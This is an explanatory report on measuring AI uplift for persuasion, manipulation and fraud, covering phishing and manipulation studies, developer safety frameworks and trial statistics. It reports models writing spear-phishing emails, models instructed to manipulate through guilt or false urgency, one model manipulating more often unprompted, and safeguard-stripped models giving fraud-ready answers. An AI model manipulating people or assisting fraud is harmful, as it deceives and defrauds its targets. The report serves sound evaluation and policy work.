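# Measuring How Much Frontier AI Models Help Targeted Persuasion and Fraud

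## What uplift in persuasion and fraud means

Uplift is how much more a person or group can achieve with an AI model than without it. AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers try to measure it for activities that could do serious harm, including persuasion and fraud. In the usual experiment, some people receive a message from a model or talk with one, others receive something else, and the researchers compare what the two groups then believe or do.

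Suppose a person with no special skill wants to trick a thousand strangers into giving up their passwords. Without a model, the easiest approach is to send everyone the same generic email. Looking up each stranger and writing about something they care about works better, but it takes time and some talent. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent test emails to 101 volunteers recruited around universities. A generic scam email got 12% of its recipients to click the link, while emails that a model had researched, written and sent on its own got 54%. When the researchers did the same research and writing by hand for four targets, it took them about 34 minutes per target, while using the model cost about four cents per target. At those rates, a thousand targets would take roughly 560 hours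 by hand, or cost about $40 with the model.

A thousand strangers who never signed up for a study might click less often than study participants, and a click doesn't necessarily lead to a stolen password. Still, the person in this example has gained in two ways, a higher click rate and a far lower cost, and a study can find either without the other.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion here means any influence, fair or unfair, aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, divides persuasion by method. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its goal, and works only if the evidence holds up when the target examines it. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the target's ability to reason, for instance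 by exploiting a bias. The study treats deception as manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead emphasises awareness, describing manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) likewise describes manipulation as often covert, with the influencer's intentions hidden.

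Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up money, information or access. Under one definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the deceiver first gains the victim's "confidence and trust". Phishing is social engineering through a deceptive message that gets the recipient to click, pay or disclose something, and spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. Heiding and colleagues distinguish three levels of tailoring: messages that use almost no knowledge of the target, messages that use the target's workplace or field of study, and messages that draw on the target's latest projects and collaborators.

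Some ordinary cases are hard to classify under these definitions. A salesperson might list three true advantages of an investment fund and none of its risks. If the buyer knows this is a sales pitch, the goal is open and the buyer can ask about the risks, so it counts as ordinary persuasion. If the salesperson presents the same list as a neutral summary, the goal is hidden and the case is closer to manipulation. The comparison material in the DeepMind study is also close to the line between persuasion and manipulation. In its public policy experiments, participants who did not talk to the model read six cards whose arguments all favoured one side, presented as opinions summarised from top search results.

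A stranger might write to a lonely man every day for a month, asking about his work and remembering his daughter's name, while planning to ask for money in the fifth week. The hidden purpose makes the exchange manipulation, and the plan to turn his trust into money makes it social engineering. A reviewer who read any single message would probably find nothing wrong with it, so a test that grades messages one at a time will miss both.

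*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of someone who prompts a model to guilt-trip a person into donating to charity. This requires no lie, and the cause may be good, but the influence works on the target's emotions and bypasses deliberation. The same paper notes that a test for bypassed reason would miss some manipulation, because charm and peer pressure can be manipulative without seeming to bypass reason. Since no single test catches every case, evaluators tend to count specific behaviours. Akbulut and colleagues count eight, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. This makes manipulation practical to measure, but it misses behaviours that aren't on the list, such as charm.

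### Two routes to harm

A model can do harm by talking directly to the target, as a chatbot that argues, befriends or sells. Akbulut and colleagues tested only this route, and they state that they did not assess the model as a tool for producing manipulative content for someone else's campaign.

In the other route, the model helps a human attacker. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) divides such a crime into six stages: planning, gathering information about the target, faking identities or documents, engaging the victim, evading detection, and scaling up. Only one of these involves talking to the victim. The team, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave fourteen models requests from every stage and graded the answers, partly against what experts thought a web search would find. Of the answers, 67.5%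 were refusals or went no further than such a search. Only 5.6% contained material ready for use in a fraud or something more advanced, but the figure rose to 22.5% for models altered to remove their safeguards.

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave relatively minimal uplift through information unless the attacker made extensive efforts to get around the safeguards. I read this as a finding about the models' answers more than about what attackers could do with them, because another model graded the answers and no human novice tried to use them. An average over thousands of answers is also a poor measure of how much the models help a patient attacker, who can keep asking until they get one good answer.

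One operation can combine these routes. The automated tool that Heiding and colleagues built did the attacker's research and wrote the text the target read.

### Four forms of uplift

A model might help an attacker deceive strangers by raising the share who fall for it, cutting the cost of each attempt, letting the attacker reach more people, or removing the need for a skill such as fluent writing. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) count any of these gains as uplift only if it goes beyond what conventional tools already allow, so the comparison is with someone who still has a search engine. They propose expressing uplift as a ratio of performance with and without the model.

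Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, show how such gains combine. They model the expected yearly harm from a type of attack as a product:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

A lower skill requirement raises the number of attackers, while lower cost and wider reach raise the number of attempts. A more convincing message raises the chance of success (efficacy uplift). The ability to go after larger and better-defended victims (target uplift) can raise the damage. These factors multiply, so a gain in any one of them is enough to increase total harm. For example, a scammer who succeeds with 1% of targets and moves from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 goes from 10 victims to 100, even if the message is no more convincing.

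Murray and colleagues modelled nine attack scenarios and estimated that the AI systems of late 2025 increased risk most in amateur phishing. The size of that increase deserves little weight, because the estimates for this scenario came from language models playing experts and rested on benchmarks of hacking skill rather than social engineering. Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Counterintuitively, the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any scenario, partly because the simulated experts expected extra attempts to raise the risk of getting caught.

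In the phishing trial, emails written by human experts got 54% of recipients to click, the same as the model's emails, so the model's only advantage over an expert was saving time. The size of that saving depends on whether each target needs a separate email. The experts wrote a single email for their whole group of about 25 people, which takes little time per person, while the figure of 34 minutes comes from researching and writing to each target separately. The saving matters when the targets have little in common. Heiding and colleagues argue that one shared email would do badly in that case, but they did not test this.

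Evidence on skill comes mostly from people who work on abuse professionally. The practitioners interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) expect easy-to-use tools to bring in more attackers, and they describe attackers who can now write in languages they do not speak. Those attackers gain a new population of victims even if their success rate among the old one stays the same. Nobody has yet measured the effects that these practitioners observe or expect.

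### How an experiment separates the model's effect from everything else

People who change their minds after talking to a model might have changed them anyway. A randomised experiment accounts for this by assigning access to the model by chance. With 1,000 volunteers, for example, a coin toss for each person would give about 500 of them the model and leave the rest as a control group. Apart from access to the model, the two groups then differ only by chance in age, mood and everything else.

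In the finance part of the DeepMind study, participants divided a sum of money between a safe fund and a risky one. They then either talked to a model that argued for one of the funds or read cards that did the same. Among those whose initial choice went against the argument, 65% switched after talking to a model instructed to manipulate, and 35% switched after reading the cards. Only the difference, 30 percentage points, can be attributed to the model. Because measuring people beforehand is no substitute for a randomised control group, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about the word "baseline", which some researchers use for a control group and others for a measurement of the same people beforehand.

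That difference is 30 percentage points, which is one percentage subtracted from the other. The relative increase is about 85%, so the same change can sound much larger in a headline that uses the relative figure.

Many studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. With the model, 327 people switched funds and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, which gives 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44, where 1 would mean no difference. People with the model were 1.85 times as likely to switch as people with the cards, and readers often confuse this figure with the odds ratio.

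A confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the fund switchers, the 95% interval on the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 4.51, comfortably above 1. Other results from Akbulut and colleagues look different:

| Outcome | With the model | With cards | Difference | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the other fund | 65.1% | 35.2% | +30.0 pp | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
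| Donated to a policy group | 14.7% | 12.1% | +2.6 pp | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Grew firmer in a health preference* | 50.0% | 57.7% | −7.7 pp | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |

*In this row the model had a goal but no instruction to manipulate. In the other two it had both.

The interval for donations includes 1, so the experiment cannot rule out that the model made no difference. It also cannot rule out an odds ratio of 1.5. In the health row, the whole interval lies below 1, which means the model did worse than a few cards. Because of results like this, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers the neutral term "treatment effect" to "uplift", which presupposes an improvement.

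The model and the human experts scored the same in the phishing trial, but each group had only about 25 people, so the trial could easily have missed a sizeable advantage for either. A simple calculation gives a 95% interval on the difference of roughly 28 percentage points either way.

### Efficacy and propensity

Everything in the table measures efficacy, which is how much the model changes what people believe or do. Propensity is how often the model attempts persuasion or manipulation under given instructions. Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity in their public policy conversations, using another model to check each response for the eight manipulative behaviours. These behaviours appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal to argue for.

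The extra manipulation had very little effect on the policy outcomes. In the more manipulative condition, 175 of 1,193 participants donated money, compared with 174 of 1,192 in the other. The two conditions did not differ significantly on any of the other policy outcomes either. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of belief, but the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. In the health experiments, however, the model with instructions to manipulate changed more people's preferences than the one without.

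Akbulut and colleagues treat the two measures as tracking different harms. A manipulation attempt wrongs the target even if it fails, while a change in belief or behaviour can hurt the target regardless of how the model caused it. Training a model to make fewer appeals to guilt reduces some of the first harm but may leave the model just as able to change people's minds.

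## What safety frameworks ask these tests to show

Developers run these tests mainly to decide whether a new model is fit for release and how much protection it needs. The largest developers have published policies, called safety frameworks, that set out in advance how they will decide. A typical framework names a few kinds of severe harm, sets a level of capability for each, and commits the developer to extra safeguards once a model reaches that level. Developers disagree about whether persuasion and fraud belong on the list. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own that September.

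### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company sets what it calls Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches one could, without extra safeguards, raise the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the level for harmful manipulation with version 3.0 of the framework, and version 3.1, of April 2026, keeps the same definition. It applies to a model that possesses certain abilities, and nearly every phrase leaves the evaluator something to settle:

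| Words of the definition | What the evaluator has to settle |
|---|---|
| "manipulative capabilities sufficient to enable it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" | How big a change is substantial |
| "in identified high stakes contexts" | Which contexts count, since the framework has no list |
| "over the course of interactions with the model" | How long the target talks with the model, and how often |
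| "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" | How much harm is severe, since the framework has no figure |

"Additional" here means compared with a world without generative AI. The third phrase matters most for fraud, because it describes a model that talks to its target. The definition doesn't clearly cover a criminal who has a model write emails and then sends them himself. Phishing might count towards the separate cyber level if it enables a high-impact attack on a company, but a scam that empties one person's savings account doesn't clearly fit either level.

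The company labels the manipulation level "exploratory", calls the research behind it nascent, and warns that the level may change substantially. Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier for capabilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. It covers weapons and AI research but not manipulation, so a model that made fraud moderately worse would not trigger anything.

In practice the company acts on an earlier signal, the alert threshold, which is set a little below the level. It should flag a model whose successors might reach the level before the next full round of tests. When a model crosses the threshold, staff assess how close it is to the level and draw up a response, usually extra safeguards. If they judge that the model is still far from the level and its risks remain acceptable, they may move the threshold instead. Before releasing a model that reaches the level, the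 company needs a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. That argument may take into account that a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards.

### The Gemini results

Google DeepMind (2026) describes the evaluations in its large manipulation study as the foundation for how it tests its own models. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers a smaller trial of the same type, with 610 participants. Some talked with a model instructed to persuade them and given manipulative techniques it could use, while the rest read flashcards. On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the flashcards did. The two models did not differ significantly. Google DeepMind concluded that the results "did not near alert thresholds" and that Gemini 3 Pro had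 not reached the level.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, even when it wasn't instructed to persuade. This didn't affect the verdict, because the company bases its framework on harmful outcomes and so relies mainly on measures of efficacy.

The trial found no difference between the models, but it was too small to rule out a gain of a few percentage points from one model to the next, and several such gains would add up. Even if 421 people talked to each model, the most consistent with the reported numbers, the 95% interval on the difference would extend about 7 points either side of the estimate for an outcome near 50%.

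Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that the model's highest odds ratio for belief change against the non-AI baseline was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold. If 35% of people changed their minds after reading cards, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 66% did so after talking to the model. That is a large effect, but placing it below the threshold may still be right, since the level requires severe harm and a changed answer in a paid online study does no harm by itself.

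Outsiders cannot check the verdict, because Google DeepMind published the score but did not give the threshold's value in either document. In *Gemini 3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the Gemini 3 Pro safety report as a whole withholds key information or makes it hard to understand, although he did not think the model posed a frontier safety problem. His complaint is fair as it applies to manipulation.

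### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It graded models in each category from low to critical. A model graded medium for persuasion could match typical human-written content at changing political beliefs, while one graded critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI committed to releasing only models that scored medium or below in every category, including persuasion, once safeguards were in place. It graded several models medium for persuasion, including GPT-4o and o1, partly based on automated tests.

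In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its safety framework and removed persuasion as a category. Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible at that scale or cost without frontier AI), and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions. It said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

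Critics responded in *Fortune* that month. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had founded a nonprofit to detect political deepfakes, called the change a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, argued that it ignored context, since persuasion can be gravely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. She objects more to the criteria than to how OpenAI applied them. The definition starts at thousands of deaths, so harm to vulnerable individuals counts only if the total reaches that scale.

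### The European code and other developers

Three months after that decision, the European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess their most capable models for four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. The code defines this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Signatories must evaluate their models for this risk and decide in advance what level they will accept, but the code does not set that level.

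OpenAI signed, which committed it to assessing roughly what it had just stopped tracking. Google and Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes assessments of harmful manipulation, weapons and cyber attacks. Meta refused to sign.

The code still fits fraud poorly because it focuses on democratic processes and fundamental rights. A gang that defrauds pensioners one at a time is not clearly distorting the behaviour of a large population.

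Meta addressed fraud more directly in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. It lists widespread economic damage from long-running, large-scale scams as a catastrophic outcome under cybersecurity. Meta's test is whether a model would uniquely enable such an outcome, which is hard to meet because criminal groups already run these scams with human staff. Anthropic, by contrast, made no commitments about highly persuasive models in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024. It acknowledged that they could be a risk, but held back on the grounds that nobody yet understood the capability well enough.

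### Does fraud belong in a safety framework?

Fraud may belong in these frameworks because, although a single scam ruins a household at worst, a model that helps with millions of scams might do as much damage as a single catastrophe. Whether the added losses would reach OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars depends heavily on which estimate of current losses one accepts. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in internet crime losses for 2024, while the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, which extrapolates from surveys, put worldwide scam losses at just over $1 trillion. An extra $200 billion a year would be twelve times the FBI's figure but only about a fifth of the Alliance's. The FBI's figure misses a great deal because it includes only what victims report to the agency, mostly from the United States. Surveys can overestimate losses if a few respondents claim very large ones.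 The added losses could plausibly reach the threshold, but nobody has shown that AI would add that much.

A separate objection is that losses from fraud build up over months, which gives banks and police time to respond. Google DeepMind accepts this point about manipulation, and cites the slower pace of the harm and society's ability to defend itself as reasons not to require the most costly security for the model's weights, the files anyone would need to run a copy. OpenAI goes further, since its criteria exclude harms that build up slowly unless they cannot be remedied. Google DeepMind's inference is better, because time to respond helps only if someone notices the rise in harm, and testing is one way to notice it.

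A threshold for a single model may not capture this kind of harm. In the phishing trial by Heiding and colleagues, the model matched human experts' click rate at a lower cost, so its odds ratio against them would be 1. An alert threshold based on odds ratios would register no change, even if attackers used the savings to send a hundred times as many messages. The harm also depends on how many criminals adopt the model and how well banks block payments, which no test of the model can measure. A threshold could still include cost and reach, but the existing ones miss most of the uplift to fraud because they were written with conversation or catastrophe in mind.

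OpenAI instead writes rules and watches for violations. A provider that sees thousands of accounts can spot a pattern that no single message would reveal, and it can act on crimes that no evaluator thought to test for. However, it can't monitor models that people download and run themselves. The developer has to judge the risk of these models before release, because it can't take the weights back.

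Rules also work only if the model follows them. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would argue for harmful positions, including on radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any persuasion request, without any attempt to trick it. Google DeepMind, the company with a manipulation level, therefore had the model that refused least. The level can still be useful, because it concerns how effectively a model persuades, while the paper measured how readily models attempt persuasion. But the result shows that a framework can clear a model on capability while its everyday safeguards against persuasion are weak. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a long assessment of harmful manipulation,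 but its chapters on the robustness of misuse safeguards cover only cyber attacks and weapons.

Monitoring for policy violations catches some of the people who misuse a model, and a capability test helps the developer judge how much damage those it misses could do.

### From a framework's words to a testable statement

None of these frameworks contains a claim specific enough for an evaluator to test directly. The phrase "substantially change beliefs and behavior," for example, is broad enough to include good teaching. Before designing a trial, the evaluator has to write a falsifiable claim that specifies who uses the model, on whom, through what channel, with what outcome and at what scale. The two claims below are illustrations, and their numbers are assumptions.

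| | Fraud | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One person with no experience of fraud | A campaign group that gives a chatbot a hidden goal |
| Target | Adults over 60 who don't know the sender | Voters in a national referendum |
| Channel | Text chats lasting up to three weeks | One ten-minute conversation |
| Outcome | The target agrees to make a payment | The target votes for the campaign's side |
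| Scale | Five times as many victims a month as with a search engine alone | 5 percentage points more switch sides than after reading a leaflet, in an electorate of 40 million |

For fraud, the trial would compare novices using the model with novices using only a search engine, and would replace the payment with a harmless proxy outcome. If the entire 95% interval for the ratio of victims were below five, the statement would be false for that model. If the interval ran from two to nine, the trial would be too small to show whether the statement was true. Evaluators who wanted an early warning could set an alert at a ratio of three.

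The evaluator then has to connect the ratio to severe harm. Suppose a novice defrauds two people a month without the model and ten with it, taking $5,000 from each. The model adds eight victims a month, or $480,000 in losses a year per novice. About 2,100 such novices would add $1 billion in losses, but adding $200 billion would take about 417,000. The trial can measure the extra victims per novice, but the number of people who would take up fraud has to come from crime data or expert judgement, and the verdict depends equally on both numbers.

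For persuasion, the main constraint is how many voters the chatbot can reach. Suppose a campaign is behind by 49% to 51% and needs slightly more than 1% of all voters to switch. If the chatbot switches 5% of the people who talk to it, beyond those a leaflet would switch, the campaign has to get a fifth of the electorate, or 8 million people, into a ten-minute conversation. If half of the effect fades before polling day, it needs 16 million. The trial therefore needs a follow-up survey weeks later, and someone has to find out separately how many voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot.

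## Choosing a baseline and calculating uplift

The fraud claim above uses a novice with a search engine as its baseline, and the persuasion claim uses a leaflet. A different baseline can change the measured uplift by a factor of two or more, even with the same model and targets. Evaluators therefore have to choose the baseline and how to express the comparison before they collect any data.

### Three arms and two ratios

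Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three groups, or arms, for an uplift trial. In the first, people work without AI but keep search engines and whatever other tools they would normally use (H, for human alone). In the second, the model does the task by itself (AI). In the third, people work with the model (HAI). Two ratios summarise the results:

U = HAI / H

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

U is the uplift ratio. A value of 1 means that the model added nothing, and 5 means that people did five times as well with it. S is the synergy ratio, which compares people using the model with whichever did better alone, the people or the model. If S is above 1, the combination outperformed both. If U is high but S is close to 1, the people may be mostly passing on the model's output.

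The distinction comes from research on ordinary work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) separated augmentation, where the combination outperforms the human alone, from synergy, where it outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated that analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons also tested AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

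If the same holds for fraud, a trial that tests only novices using a model will underestimate the threat, because a criminal can let the model work alone. Whether it does is uncertain, because the researchers gathered papers from fields such as education, programming and medicine, and the effects varied widely between experiments. But an AI-alone arm adds little to a trial's budget, since it needs no extra participants.

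### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator runs a phishing trial with four arms and counts how many recipients click a harmless link. All the numbers here are invented.

| Who writes the emails | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Novice alone (H) | 4% |
| Novice with AI (HAI) | 10% |
| AI alone (AI) | 9% |
| Expert alone | 20% |

These four rates support several different summaries:

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
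|---|---|---|
| Uplift ratio, U | 10 / 4 | 2.5 |
| Difference | 10 − 4 | 6 pp |
| Synergy ratio, S | 10 / 9 | about 1.1 |
| Ratio to the expert | 10 / 20 | 0.5 |

A newspaper could accurately report that the model more than doubles a novice's success, and the developer could accurately reply that a novice with the model is only half as effective as an expert. The synergy ratio matters because it indicates how little the novice contributes. The model gets 9% on its own, so a criminal could probably automate the whole operation.

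### Where the ratio misleads

U has no finite value when H is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this case as infinite uplift and call it a "novel-capability flag", which warrants the highest scrutiny because the model has let people do something they could not do before. That makes sense if the task is impossible without the model, but a click rate of zero may be due to chance. If a novice's true click rate is 1%, a batch of 100 emails will get no clicks 37% of the time. A single click in the other arm would then raise the flag.

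A high baseline limits how large U can be. No click rate can exceed 100%, so U cannot exceed 1/H. If half the people in the control arm already do what the evaluator is measuring, U cannot exceed 2. Vaccaro and colleagues give a U of at least 5 as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern, but no model can reach that unless the baseline is 20% or lower. In Google DeepMind's finance experiment, 35% of participants switched funds after reading cards, so U could not have reached 3 even if everyone had switched after talking to the model. A threshold of 5 suits outcomes with no upper limit, such as the number of victims per month.

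The ratio also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. If the share of people who click rises from 4% to 10%, the ratio is 2.5, but the share who don't click falls from 96% to 90%, a ratio of 0.94. An odds ratio avoids this problem because counting the opposite outcome just gives the reciprocal.

A threshold can also be set as a difference. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, includes a hypothetical threshold of 30 percentage points of novice uplift. A rise of that size gives a U of 8.5 from a baseline of 4%, but only 1.6 from a baseline of 50%. Differences work badly for rare outcomes. If a scam catches 0.1% of the people it reaches and a model raises that to 1%, the difference is only 0.9 percentage points, but the scammer has ten times as many victims.

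Neither measure works for every outcome, so evaluators help readers most by publishing the raw result for each arm, from which readers can calculate whichever measure they need. Vaccaro and colleagues ask developers to publish all three arms' scores along with the ratios and their confidence intervals.

### How large a trial has to be

In the hypothetical trial, the 95% interval for U runs from about 1.9 to 3.2 with 2,000 recipients in each arm, and from about 0.8 to 7.7 with 100. The smaller trial's result is therefore consistent with a model that slightly hinders novices and with one that makes them more than seven times as effective.

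Even the larger trial provides little evidence about synergy. The interval for S runs from 0.92 to 1.35, so the novice may be helping or hindering. Reliably distinguishing a 9% click rate from a 10% one would take about 22,000 recipients per arm.

These intervals also assume that every recipient is an independent observation, so they are probably too narrow. The model might raise the abilities of the novices who write the emails, and recipients of the same novice's email are likely to respond alike. Suppose 20 novices in each arm write to 100 recipients each, and only 2% of the variation in clicking comes from differences between novices. Each arm's 2,000 recipients then provide about as much information as 670 independent ones, and the interval for U widens to between 1.6 and 3.9. If a single novice wrote all the emails in an arm, the result would mostly reflect that person's talent.

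Power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, at the usual 5% significance level. The size of that effect largely determines how many recipients the trial needs. Detecting a rise from 4% to 20%, a U of 5, takes about 100 independent recipients per arm, while detecting a rise from 4% to 10% takes about 460. A trial designed to detect a U of 5 would therefore have less than a 40% chance of detecting the smaller rise, even though criminals using the model would get two and a half times as many victims.

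Evaluators disagree about how strict the significance level should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.5% for new claims, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a dangerous model, and they want lenient corrections when a trial tests many outcomes. The stricter level would cut the power of the 460-recipient trial from 95% to about 79%, and restoring 95% power would take about 710 recipients per arm. For safety decisions, the lenient approach seems better as long as a positive result leads first to a larger trial, because a developer can recover more easily from a false alarm than from releasing a dangerous model.

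### Showing that a model adds little

Developers often want to show that a model gives no meaningful uplift. A non-significant result can't establish this, because a small trial will produce one for almost any model. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published tests of harmful uplift, mostly about chemical and biological weapons and none about persuasion or fraud. Three of the nine tests had ten or fewer people or teams in each arm, and none of those three found a significant effect.

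An equivalence test is designed for this purpose. The evaluator first decides which effects would be too small to matter, then checks that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those bounds. Suppose the bounds are 2 percentage points either way, and novices get a 4% click rate alone and 4.5% with the model. This difference isn't statistically significant with either 200 or 2,000 independent recipients per arm. With 2,000, the interval runs from −0.5 to +1.5 points, which is evidence of safety because it rules out uplift above the bound. With 200, it runs from −2.8 to +3.8, so the evaluator can't rule out a larger uplift.

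Evaluators need to justify the bounds as carefully as the data. Even a bound of two percentage points allows a U of 1.5, or 50% more victims, when the baseline is 4%. Evaluators also have to set the bounds before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose bounds wide enough to contain the interval they calculated.

### When the control group uses AI anyway

These calculations all assume that people in the control arm work without AI. Chatbots are free and easy to reach, so some people will use one anyway, especially in an unsupervised online study. Suppose 30% of the novices in the hypothetical control arm do this and get the same 10% click rate as the novices allowed to use AI. This contamination raises the control arm's rate from 4% to 5.8% and lowers U from 2.5 to 1.7, which makes the model look safer than it is.

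*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking what participants use, for instance with activity logs or screen recordings, while still comparing the arms as assigned. Dropping the rule-breakers would undo the randomisation, because they may be more skilled or more motivated than the rest. A second calculation can correct for the rule-breaking. As assigned, the arms differ by 4.2 points in click rate and by 70 points in the share of people who used the model. Dividing 4.2 by 0.7 gives the true effect, 6 points. This correction works only if the evaluator knows how many people broke the rule and if assignment affects the click rate only through use of the model.

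A search-engine baseline has a related weakness. Major search engines now answer many queries with AI-written summaries, so a participant can get help from a language model without breaking any rule.

### The case for describing instead of testing

Some researchers think that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, to carry out a harmless three-day procedure with bacteria. Five could use a ChatGPT model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the other group finished, for a U of 3. After second attempts, the totals were four and three, and U fell to 1.3. If the model made no difference, chance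 would still produce a first-attempt gap at least as large as the one observed about half the time.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. They prefer to record which mistakes people make at each stage and how they use the model. While preparing the study, for example, they noticed that volunteers kept getting instructions from an earlier version of the AI to press a red button on equipment that had none. This error suggests where safeguards might work, and a comparison of success rates would have missed it. They also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish, since a task that most people can do without the AI leaves little room to measure uplift.

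Their argument is convincing for a laboratory procedure that takes three days and constant supervision. It is much weaker for a phishing email or a ten-minute chat, where the outcome is a click or a rating and researchers can afford thousands of participants. A scam that runs for weeks is closer to the laboratory procedure. For any task, watching five people can reveal how a model helps, but the sample is too small to rule out an effect if none appears.

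Their own rule of thumb for sample size still implies large trials. They suggest having at least 100 people use the model when an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. But 100 people would produce at least one such success only 63% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 300 people.

### The same AI against different humans

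A "human baseline" can draw on people of widely varying ability. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. Each participant had a text conversation with a persuader, without knowing whether it was a person or one of several leading AI models. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

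The AI persuaders shifted people's ratings by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. The human persuaders did less well, by an amount that depended on who they were:

| Human persuaders | Background and incentives | Their effect | AI's lead | AI's effect ÷ theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp | 2.7 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 of the best from a contest of 1,154; prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp | 1.8 |
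| Professional canvassers | 19 people with a median of about 10,000 career conversations; £140 an hour | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp | 1.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people, including four world champions; chose the topics and had about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp | 1.6 |

An evaluator who tested only random laypeople would have reported an AI lead almost twice as large as its lead over the debaters. Experience did not reliably predict how persuasive people were, since the canvassers did about as well as the tournament winners, perhaps because canvassers normally rely on voice and presence. The ratios in the last column compare AI alone with a human alone. They are not uplift ratios in the sense of U, because no arm had a person using the AI. They therefore show what a campaign would gain by replacing its staff with AI, but not what it would gain by giving its staff AI to use.

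Hackenburg and colleagues found no good evidence that the human average hid a few people who were more persuasive than the AI. Across the first two experiments, the most persuasive person had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI's.

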